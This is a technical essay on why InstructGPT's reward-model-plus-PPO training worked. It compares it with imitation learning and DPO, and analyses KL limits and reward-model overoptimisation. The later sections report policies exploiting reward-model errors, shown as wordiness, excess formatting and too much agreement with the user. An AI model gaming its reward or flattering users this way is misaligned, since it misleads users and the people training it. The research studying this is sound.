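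The result requires the original model to have two properties. First, its solutions must vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer, which Setlur and colleagues call heterogeneity. An imitator then has to reproduce a mixture of fast and slow solutions without being told which ones are worth more. Second, the model must have a reasonable chance of writing solutions that score well above its own average, which they call anti-concentration, because training on the scores needs better solutions to reinforce.

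The proof also assumes that the expert stays fairly close to the original model. This excludes the cases where demonstrations are most useful, in which an expert shows the model something it would almost never write. The proof doesn't assume that checking a solution is easier than producing one, so it holds even if the sceptics are right that checking is often just as hard.

Setlur and colleagues tested the prediction with GPT-2 on an artificial task, in which a correct solution had to contain a hidden sequence of tokens. They collected demonstrations for the imitator by sampling from the original model until it produced a correct solution. Reinforcement learning did better than imitation, and its lead grew as they increased both the amount of data and the length of the solutions. In mathematics experiments with Llama models, imitation did worse when the original model's solutions varied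 more.

InstructGPT probably met the theorem's conditions on the original model, at least loosely. Its SFT models wrote answers of varying quality, and the success of best-of-n sampling in AlpacaFarm shows that such a model can write answers well above its own average. But the theorem is about correctness, not preferences, and the advantage it predicts is small when answers are as short as most of InstructGPT's. The theorem's learner also guards against errors by maximising the lowest plausible score, as in the pessimistic method described earlier, whereas PPO uses the reward model's score without allowing for such errors.

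### Was the comparison fair?

OpenAI's labellers ranked answers to more than twice as many prompts as they wrote answers for, so the SFT model may have done worse partly because it had less data. But more demonstrations of the same kind might not have helped much. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the public FLAN tasks, the reward model's score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. In AlpacaFarm, a model trained on five times as many demonstrations still did worse than PPO, although the extra demonstrations may have been worse.

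The source of the prompts may have mattered more than the number of examples. Customers supplied 11% of the prompts for the demonstrations, 80% for the rankings and all of them for PPO. The main evaluation also used customer prompts, so PPO trained on the kind of request used in the test, while the SFT model learned mostly from requests that labellers had made up. The published results don't separate this advantage from the advantage of using a reward.

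OpenAI chose the final version of the SFT model by the reward model's score. This favoured the SFT model in the evaluation, because it had already benefited slightly from the human comparisons.

Imitation can also make fuller use of a reward model by training on answers that the reward model has selected. In AlpacaFarm, picking the best of 1,024 samples achieved about three fifths of PPO's gain. A model that learned to imitate the selected answers perfectly would do as well as picking the best sample, so this figure is a rough estimate of what such training could achieve.

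Repeating the process as the model improves might help further. In the chemistry experiment, 1–0 Reinforce did about as well as GRPO. It amounts to training the model to imitate its own correct answers, sampling new ones as it improves. The imitation method tested by Setlur and colleagues did worse than reinforcement learning, but it used solutions from the original model only and treated every correct one as equally good. Imitation becomes a simple form of reinforcement learning when a judge chooses which of the model's own answers to imitate and chooses again as the model changes.

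A fairer test of InstructGPT's method would give two groups of labellers the same customer prompts and the same number of hours. One group would write answers and the other would rank the model's answers. Researchers would train one model on the written answers, a second on answers selected by a reward model, and a third with PPO against the same reward model, then have separate judges compare all three. If the first model did as well as the third, OpenAI's gain came largely from its choice of data. If the second matched the third but the first did not, the gain came from judging the model's answers, and PPO was only one way to use those judgements.

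## Why train a reward model instead of fitting the policy directly to the comparisons?

OpenAI could have trained the policy directly to agree with the labellers' rankings, without a reward model. But Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which using a reward model gives better results, even though it can lose information about what labellers prefer and can't add any. They also note that the developers of the most capable models almost always use one.

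### Fitting the policy to the comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published a year after InstructGPT, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the earlier formula for the optimal policy, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

For a language model, Z(x), the sum over every possible answer, is far too large to compute. But it is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula:

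P(a preferred to b) = σ( β log( π*(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) − β log( π*(b | x) / π₀(b | x) ) ).

The policy's own probabilities now predict the labellers' choices. DPO therefore trains the policy with the same loss as a reward model, using the score

r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

This is the policy's implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more probable than under the reference policy, and negative for answers that training has made less probable.

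In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Each is 1.55 lower than the original reward, and a constant shift like this doesn't affect comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, such a shift can turn any reward into some policy's implicit reward. So in principle, DPO can fit any preferences that a reward model can.

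Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, by an amount proportional to σ( r̂(x, b) − r̂(x, a) ), where a is the preferred answer. This weight is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal. It falls to 0.12 if the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to 0.88 if it trails by two, so training concentrates on the pairs the policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

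"Direct Preference Optimization" reports experiments in which skipping the reward model did no harm. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

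However, PPO is hard to tune, so a poor result may reflect the implementation. In the team's dialogue experiment, a publicly available PPO model did no better than an untuned base model with any prompt or sampling temperature the team tried, while best-of-128 sampling with a reward model did about as well as DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Xu and colleagues later found PPO consistently beat DPO when trained with large batches and a few other adjustments.

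### Why the two routes should agree

Any policy can serve as a judge. The logarithm of the probability it gives to an answer is a sum over the answer's tokens,

r_π(x, y) = Σ log π( token | prompt and earlier tokens ),

and this sum can be used as a score. Swamy and colleagues call such a judge a local reward model. An ordinary reward model, which reads the finished answer and outputs one number, is a global one.

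Swamy and colleagues prove that training a reward model and fitting the policy directly lead to the same policy if local and global reward models can express exactly the same scoring functions. Both methods start by minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same best function, which one stores in a reward model and the other in a policy. Optimising against the reward model then means finding the policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the distribution that the reward defines. The directly fitted policy already has that distribution, so the second stage produces the same policy.

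The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum at every stage. The version with a reference policy also assumes that the network can represent the best-fitting policies. But the proof doesn't assume anything about how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover, so a shortage of data can't by itself explain why one method does better.

### Testing the theorem

Swamy and colleagues compared the two approaches on Reddit summaries, using Pythia, an open family of language models. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 human-written summaries. For the direct approach, they then ran DPO once over about 93,000 human comparisons. For the reward-model approach, they added one layer to the same fine-tuned model and trained it on the same comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a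 new pair for DPO. This training is called online because the pairs come from the policy, whereas training on the fixed human comparisons is offline.

Both routes used the same training loss, settings and number of updates, so only the pairs differed. GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. The win rates below, from Swamy and colleagues, are averages over three training runs.

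| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of updates, the online policies had win rates about six or seven percentage points higher than the offline ones. Even a policy already trained on the human comparisons improved when it trained on new pairs from a reward model that had learned from those same comparisons.

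The online route could have led because it was better at producing answers that GPT-4o rates highly. To check, the team also scored the policies by how well they fitted the comparisons and how far they had moved from the reference policy. Online training improved the offline policy by this measure too. That would have been impossible if offline DPO had already found the best policy by that measure, so the theorem's assumption of exact optimisation probably failed in practice, although it could have failed for both routes.

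The design also rules out an explanation that Swamy and colleagues associate with Razin and colleagues (2025), based on the spread of the reward model's scores. DPO uses only which summary won, not the scores. The experiment is limited as evidence about InstructGPT, because InstructGPT's PPO stage used the scores and kept sampling as the policy changed, while the online DPO policy wrote all its summaries at the start of a round.

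### Fresh samples and easier optimisation

Tang and colleagues (2024) concluded that feedback on the policy's own samples is more useful than feedback on older answers. Swamy and colleagues object that this feedback came from a reward model that had learned only from the older answers. Someone with unlimited computing power could even calculate the optimal policy from the reward model without drawing any samples.

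But redundant information can make a problem easier to solve with limited computing power. Filling in a few more squares of a sudoku helps, even if the original numbers already determine the solution. Fresh pairs might help a policy in the same way. To test this, the team added the posts from the SFT dataset, which gave the policy almost three times as many pairs labelled by the reward model, but the win rate hardly changed.

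This is evidence against the idea that extra pairs of any kind make optimisation easier. It is weaker evidence against the value of fresh samples, because the added pairs covered more posts but came from the same starting policy. Sampling again after the policy changed might have had a different effect.

Xu and colleagues had suggested that offline training is more likely to get stuck in poor solutions, but they compared DPO with PPO, which optimise the policy differently. Swamy and colleagues used the same loss and optimiser for both routes, so a difference between optimisation algorithms can't explain the gap they found.

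### Staying close to the reference policy

Offline DPO checks the policy only on the answers in its dataset. Suppose labellers prefer A to B and have never seen D. These two policies fit that judgement equally well:

| Answer | Reference policy | Cautious policy | Drifting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.500 | 0.727 | 0.050 |
| B (rejected) | 0.300 | 0.073 | 0.005 |
| D (never compared) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.945 |

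Both policies make A ten times as probable as B, so their DPO loss is the same. But the drifting policy nearly always writes D, and the comparisons contain no information about D. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.33, compared with 0.17 for the cautious policy. A KL penalty calculated from the policy's own samples would distinguish them.

According to Swamy and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2024) proved that offline methods such as DPO therefore need comparisons covering more of the possible answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt it explains all of it. Adding a KL penalty based on fresh samples to DPO narrows the gap without closing it. SimPO, a related method, does well on several benchmarks with no reference policy. Online training also does better than offline training on some tasks where staying close to the starting model isn't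 particularly useful.

They add a weaker argument, that both routes in their experiment used the same form of regularisation. The online pairs came from the policy, so they covered the answers it was likely to write. If D had become common, the reward model could have given it a low score.

### Broader data

The best reward models train on more varied comparisons than most policies do, perhaps because judging is easier to learn from varied data. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A judge can learn what counts as success from a few routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, each paired with a failed route. A policy needs many more examples because it has to learn which way to turn at every junction.

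The Reddit comparisons also included summaries from many models. To test whether this variety caused the gap, the team built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the better one of each pair. Online training still improved the policy already trained on this data with offline DPO, so the reward model was useful even without varied data.

When both routes started from the SFT model, however, they did about equally well. Swamy and colleagues found this unsurprising, because the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. The result matters for InstructGPT because its labellers mostly ranked answers from SFT models. A reward model that only scored more answers from those models might have added little to training the policy directly on the rankings. Its advantage would have had to come later, once PPO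 had changed the policy so that it wrote answers unlike those the labellers had seen.

### Better judgement of unfamiliar answers

A reward model can help at that stage only if it scores new answers accurately. According to Swamy and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) argue that online training does better when the answers with the highest learned reward lie outside the comparison data. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well to unfamiliar answers than an ordinary reward model does.

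Unlike an ordinary reward model, DPO's implicit reward adds up scores for individual tokens and measures them against a reference policy. To separate the effects of these differences, Swamy and colleagues also trained a local reward model, which adds up token scores without a reference policy. On held-out human comparisons, the ordinary, or global, reward model did best, the local one came second and DPO's implicit reward came last. The team then used each of the three to choose the best of n summaries written by the SFT and DPO policies. As n increased, the win rates of the chosen summaries came to follow the same order.

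Reward models generalised better to new summaries, but they were also better on pairs like those they had trained on, so any explanation of their advantage has to account for both.

Choosing among the DPO policy's own summaries with its implicit reward also improved its results. The implicit reward could evidently pick out summaries that were better than the policy's typical output, although the same parameters produced the reward and the summaries. A global reward model was even better at choosing among summaries.

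### A simple judge and a complicated writer

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that a good reward model is simpler than a good policy, and therefore easier to learn from limited data. This is a claim about neural networks and doesn't depend on whether people find judging text easier than writing it.

A judge evaluates a finished answer. A writer has to choose each token before the rest of the answer exists, so it needs to know how promising every possible next token is. With a KL penalty, the value of a token is

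q(token) = β log Σ π₀(ending | token) · e^( r(whole answer) / β ),

where the sum runs over all the ways of finishing the answer. Suppose a note to the neighbour can open with a joke or a plain greeting, which are equally likely under the reference policy. The joke leads to an excellent note, worth 2 points, one time in ten and to a useless one, worth 0, the rest of the time. The greeting always leads to a decent note, worth 1.

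| | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of opening with the joke | 0.49 | 1.54 |
| Value of opening with the greeting | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How often the optimal policy opens with the joke | 38% | 94% |

With the weaker penalty, the policy can favour the excellent ending more strongly, so the joke becomes the better opening. The reward model only has to learn the three notes' scores, which are the same in both cases. The best policy also depends on β, the reference policy and everything that might follow each opening, and a policy trained with DPO has to learn all this from the comparisons.

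The hypothesis also assumes that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues cite several theories for this, including that the usual training algorithm tends to settle on simple solutions. If they are right, training a reward model finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons. Optimisation then finds a policy that scores well on that reward, which takes computing power but no more human data.

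In effect, the two-stage method searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would give the same result if it were restricted to the same policies, provided the networks can represent the necessary functions. Nobody knows an easy way to impose that restriction without training a reward model first.

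This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because a preference for simple rewards is an assumption built into training, and a correct assumption can improve predictions without adding information about labellers' choices. It is also consistent with the equivalence theorem, which compares the exact optima of the two routes and doesn't cover which function training finds among those that fit the data almost equally well.

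### Removing the gap

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two tasks.

In one experiment, the model had to summarise each post in two words. Choosing two words takes almost no planning, so writing a summary should be about as simple as judging one. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training summaries because no human comparisons existed for this task. A round of online training after offline DPO raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

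In the other experiment, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. A model has to know the reference summary to judge by this standard, and if it knows the reference, it can copy it. Online training gave no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

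They also compared reward models of different sizes on ordinary summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of n summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one was no better. They think this suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.

If the hypothesis is right, the gap should also disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the best policy directly. In an experiment that varied the number of comparisons, online training stayed 10 to 12 points ahead at every size tested. (The gap in the table above is only six points because it comes from a different version of the paper.) Swamy and colleagues suggest that even the full dataset was far too small to determine the best policy. They may be right, but we would also expect a steady gap if its cause had nothing to do with the amount of data.

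### Is simplicity the right explanation?

The two tests that removed the gap are the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it predicted their results and several rival explanations did not obviously do so. But both tests changed more than how hard judging is compared with writing. Two-word summaries leave less room for a policy to drift from its training data, so an online method has fewer new mistakes to correct. ROUGE-L depends on the exact wording of a summary that someone else wrote, which a reward model can't predict reliably for a new post. A poor reward model would make online training useless, whatever the reason online training usually does better.

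None of the experiments measured simplicity directly. The number of parameters limits how complicated a function a network can represent, but doesn't show how complicated a function it has learned. The result for reward models of different sizes could also mean that noise in the comparisons limited them all equally.

The argument also has a gap, because DPO's loss depends only on how the policy ranks the pairs in the dataset, and a policy could rank them correctly while still writing badly. The difficulty of writing well therefore can't directly explain why DPO's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs less accurately. The cause would have to be the form of the score. It is a sum over tokens, and the policy's next-token probabilities must add up to one, so the network may have to learn the values of unfinished answers even to rank finished ones.

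All of this evidence comes from one kind of task, and the results for reward-model size don't carry over to mathematics. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 hard problems without giving it or its judges the correct answers. Most of the judges were language models that reasoned in writing before scoring a solution. The team used some of them unchanged and trained others to judge the policy's own solutions, with labels from a larger language model instead of human comparisons. The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions after training with each judge.

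| Judge | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Best conventional reward model, 7 billion parameters | 36.1 |
| The same 1.7-billion-parameter model, unchanged | 38.8 |
| The same model, trained to judge | 37.8 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, unchanged | 41.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, trained to judge | 43.4 |
| 120-billion-parameter model, unchanged | 41.3 |

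The stronger judges mostly gave better results. Training a judge raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy in marking solutions by about ten points but barely changed the small model's. Evidently, not every network can learn to judge hard mathematics from a few thousand examples.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that successful training needs a large gap between the generator and the verifier, but they use "gap" differently from Swamy and colleagues. Aggarwal and colleagues mean a difference in ability between two models. A policy can unsurprisingly learn from a stronger judge, because the judge has knowledge that the policy lacks. Swamy and colleagues try to explain why the policy improves even when it and the judge have the same starting point and the same data.

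The 1.7-billion-parameter model that judged its own solutions comes closer to that situation, and its score rose by 3.6 points without a stronger model's help. The method also worked on open-ended requests, which are more like InstructGPT's than mathematics problems are. When the unchanged model compared pairs of its own answers, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following judged by GPT-4o, rose from 39.2% to 49.2%, or from 37.5% to 43.9% after a correction for length. Unlike InstructGPT's reward model, these judges reason before they score, which may account for part of the gain.

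### When few features matter

Shi and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a reward is easier to learn than a policy, even though both have the same number of parameters. An answer consists of two tokens, and d features describe the first. Only k of these features affect the reward, where k is much smaller than d, so most of the reward model's weights can be zero. This isn't true of the policy's weights, because the value of the first token also depends on which second tokens might follow it under the reference policy, and that dependence can involve all d features.

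One proof shows that when only k of d features matter, a reward model can learn their weights from on the order of k log d comparisons, while DPO needs on the order of d. If ten of 4,096 features matter, that is about 83 comparisons for the reward model and 4,096 for DPO, ignoring constants.

Reaching the smaller number requires searching for the best combination of k features, which is usually impractical. For a practical method, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to √(k log d / n), where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's error is at least proportional to d / n. Again ignoring constants, the reward model's guarantee is better only up to about 200,000 comparisons in this example. Beyond that, the bounds don't show which method has the lower error. The proof also gives both methods the correct weights for the second token, and Shi and colleagues designed the task to produce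 a difference. The result shows that Swamy and colleagues' explanation can be true, but not how often real preferences have this structure.

A small experiment with GPT-2 is consistent with the theory. Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of answers, by either overall quality or safety. With fewer comparisons, the reward models' scores were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards.

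They also work out which route is better with unlimited data when the networks can't represent everything they need to:

| What the networks can represent | Better route |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the optimal policy | Neither |
| The true reward only | Reward model |
| The optimal policy only | DPO |
| Neither, and both can express the same scores | Neither |
| Neither, and one can express more scores than the other | Depends on the case |

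"Better" here means never worse and sometimes strictly better. If the policy network is too limited, a reward model can still learn the true reward, and reinforcement learning can then find the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy that best fits the comparisons, which may write worse answers. If the reward model is too limited, the policy trained on it inherits its errors, which DPO avoids.

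Shi and colleagues also consider a version of online DPO that collects new human judgements of the policy's current answers. This version can beat both of the other methods when neither network is adequate and both can express the same scores. Unlike the online training in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, it adds new information about people's preferences.

### What this means for InstructGPT

OpenAI never compared InstructGPT with a policy fitted directly to the same rankings, and DPO did not yet exist. As a result, nobody knows how much of InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the SFT model depended on the separate reward model.

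InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest policy. This fits the idea that a model that judges responses well can be much simpler than one that writes them well, but OpenAI chose the size for practical reasons and published no comparison of policies trained against reward models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues' analysis suggests that fitting the policy directly could have worked better if the reward model was too small to represent the labellers' preferences.

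The reward model also let OpenAI train on more customer prompts without new labels, which DPO in its original form can't do. That may have mattered less than it seems. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO policy did better than PPO on news articles, even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled prompts, and extra prompts barely helped in Swamy and colleagues' online experiment. But InstructGPT covered a much wider range of requests than these summarisation experiments, so extra prompts could have helped it more.

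DPO has since become common, and Swamy and colleagues chose it for their experiments partly because of its "practical ubiquity". Their results show why developers can manage without a reward model. For the 1.4-billion-parameter policy, offline DPO raised the win rate over the SFT model by 23.5 points, and online training from the same starting point raised it by 29.9. Offline DPO therefore achieved almost four fifths of the online improvement, and the proportion was about the same for the larger policy. At least for Reddit summaries, most of the gain came from the comparisons themselves, regardless of how the policy learned from them.

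## Why did optimising an imperfect reward model not ruin the answers?

InstructGPT's reward model mispredicted more than a quarter of labellers' choices. Some of these errors came from the labellers' own inconsistency, but a policy trained to raise the score should have learned to exploit the rest. The usual explanation is that this didn't ruin the answers because the optimisation was mild and the policy stayed near answers the reward model could score accurately.

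OpenAI's data collection partly supports this explanation. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of the answers labellers ranked came from SFT models, and some came from PPO policies. PPO began from an SFT model, so at first the reward model was scoring answers like those it had learned from. As training changed the policy, it produced answers less like those in the comparisons, so the explanation depends on how far the policy moved. Researchers usually measure this by the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

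### How far best-of-n moves a policy

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest case to calculate. Give every answer a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so best-of-n makes an answer of rank u more probable by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers:

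KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[ log u ] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the best of n. With n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.9375, or 1.84 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper limit on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. Suppose a model can give just two answers, which are equally likely, and one scores higher. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, but the formula's value keeps growing. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. If δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. When no answer to a prompt has a probability above one in a million, the error for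 16 samples is below 0.0005 nats. A request for a note to a neighbour probably meets this condition, unlike a yes-or-no question.

### How much the reward can rise

The KL divergence also limits the gain in average reward. In the earlier derivation, the objective was β log Z minus a term that is never negative, so no policy can achieve more than β log Z. Let G be a policy's gain in average reward over the reference policy, and m the reference policy's average reward. Then

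G − β · KL ≤ β log E[ e^( (r − m)/β ) ],

where E averages over the reference policy's answers. The right-hand side depends on how often those answers get extreme scores. Rewards have sub-Gaussian tails if the average of e^( λ(r − m) ) is at most e^( λ²σ²/2 ) for every number λ. Roughly, extreme scores are then no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This makes the right-hand side at most σ²/(2β), so G ≤ β · KL + σ²/(2β). The inequality holds for every positive β, and choosing β = σ/√(2 · KL) gives the tightest limit:

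G ≤ √( 2σ² · KL ).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that no training method can beat this limit. Only rewards with fatter tails allow a larger gain. The table shows the limit and the gain from best-of-n for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible gain | Gain from best-of-n |
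|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.44 | 3.25 |

Mild optimisation can capture a large share of the gain available from a reward model. Sampling 1,024 answers instead of 16 takes 64 times the work but less than doubles the gain.

The limit applies to r, the reward model's score, so it doesn't determine whether the answers get better. If true quality also has sub-Gaussian tails, the same inequality limits how far it can rise or fall. Keeping the worst of 16 answers gives the same KL divergence as keeping the best, 1.84 nats, and lowers quality by as much as keeping the best would raise it. A small KL divergence therefore limits the damage a bad reward model can do, but the reward model's errors determine whether it does any. Mroueh also extends the limit from the reward model's score to true quality, where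 those errors reduce the improvement.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the upper limit with an exact value for the ideal policy π* under a KL penalty, without any assumption about tails. The value follows from writing the reward as β log( π*/π₀ ) plus a constant and averaging it under both policies:

G = β · [ KL(π* from π₀) + KL(π₀ from π*) ].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the earlier example with three answers and β = 1, the two divergences are 0.19 and 0.25, and the average reward rises by their sum, 0.44, from 1.30 to 1.74. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the two divergences would add up to 50 nats for every point of reward gained. So if the optimisation was mild, the main reason must be that training stopped well before reaching the ideal policy.

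### Measuring overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), published by OpenAI in the same year as InstructGPT, reported the first careful measurements of what happens when optimisation continues. The experiments needed so many judgements of true quality that collecting them from people would have been too expensive, so the team used a reward model instead. This "gold" model, InstructGPT's own 6-billion-parameter reward model, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The team trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, and used the gold model to check the results.

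The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the smaller model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d · ( α − c · d )

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · ( α − c · log d )

Here α describes the initial improvement and c the later decline, and their values differ between the two formulas. If, for example, α = 1 and c = 0.2 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples, and at 25 nats the answers are no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and then tested it successfully with 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small divergences, because its slope there is infinite.

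Larger reward models moved the peak further out and made it higher. The team tried sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters with the same data. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, but c fell steadily. With α = 1, for example, lowering c from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher score. InstructGPT had rankings for 33,000 prompts, far above this threshold, but its labels came from people who often disagreed, whereas the gold model's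 labels were always consistent.

A larger policy did not overoptimise the reward model much more than a smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between the score it optimised and the gold score was also about the same. This is mildly reassuring about InstructGPT, whose largest policy was nearly 30 times the size of its reward model, but results from two sizes are weak evidence about a policy with 175 billion parameters.

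KL divergence turned out to be a poor way to compare different methods, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting quality. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, and its gold score also took longer to decline. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

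Adding a KL penalty did not improve the best gold score available at a given divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping earlier would have. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but the team could not explain why.

Collecting fresh comparisons should help more than a penalty. If a team splits the same total distance d into k rounds, with new comparisons and a new reward model for each, the fitted curve predicts a score c · d · log k higher than a single round would give. In the example with c = 0.4, using two rounds would raise the score from 1.8 to 3.0 at the distance where the one-round score peaks. The prediction assumes that α and c stay the same in every round and that distances add up. InstructGPT's labellers ranked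 some answers from PPO policies, so its reward model probably had a little of this advantage.

These experiments can't show where InstructGPT finished on such a curve. They use its reward model as the ground truth, so they measure how well smaller networks imitate that model and leave out its own errors about what people want. They also don't cover cases where the labels themselves are wrong, as with misleading or flattering answers. There is less evidence from human judges, but it is consistent with the experiments. Human ratings of OpenAI's earlier summarising policies also rose and then fell with further optimisation, and the best-of-1,024 sampling that beat the SFT model in AlpacaFarm has a divergence of up to 6 nats. InstructGPT's 73% win rate shows that it finished above its starting point, though it may have passed its peak.

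### Why noise is less harmful than it seems

Not every error in a reward model makes answers worse. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, and that both are normally distributed and independent. An answer with a score s points above the average is then better than average by

s · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

points. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better. Half the apparent gain is illusory, but choosing higher-scoring answers always helps, however far the optimisation goes. A reward model can be very noisy and still improve a policy.

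Gao and colleagues conclude that noise of this kind can't fully explain the results, because the gold score eventually fell. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data, such as ones so long that extra length no longer helps. They had seen policies write such answers in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up.

Overoptimisation also occurs when a model is trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller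 models, and models held closer to the reference policy, relied more on length.

Over-optimisation of the reward model still occurs in commercial chatbots. Verhoeven and colleagues list wordiness, excessive formatting, vague generalities and too much agreement with the user as signs that models have exploited their reward models. They also cite recent experiments in which policies trained on noisy or even random rewards did nearly as well as those trained on a proper reward model. If that result holds up for general assistants, some of their resilience to reward errors comes from the pretrained model and the training procedure rather than from the accuracy of the reward.

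### Small average errors

A low average error on the reference policy's answers gives some protection, but only while the trained policy stays close to the reference. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as probable as it was under the reference policy, so it can't raise the average error by more than a factor of n. Suppose the reward model's scores are off by 0.05 points on average and have a standard deviation of one point. With n = 16, the average error can't exceed 0.8 points. The average score rises by 1.77 points, so true quality must rise by at least 0.9 points on average, however the errors are distributed.

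The guarantee is fragile, because with an average error of 0.2 points, the errors after selection could reach 3.2 points and true quality might fall. PPO has no such cap and can make a rare answer tens of thousands of times as probable. Its effect then depends on errors too rare to influence the reward model's average accuracy.

Reward models can also be most accurate where accuracy is least useful. Verhoeven and colleagues found that, when the user had strongly preferred one answer in a pair, the models did much better if that pair had been in their training data. On unseen pairs, a strong preference hardly improved their accuracy. Training had widened the score gaps on easy examples, when it would have been more useful on closer comparisons.

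### Heavy-tailed errors

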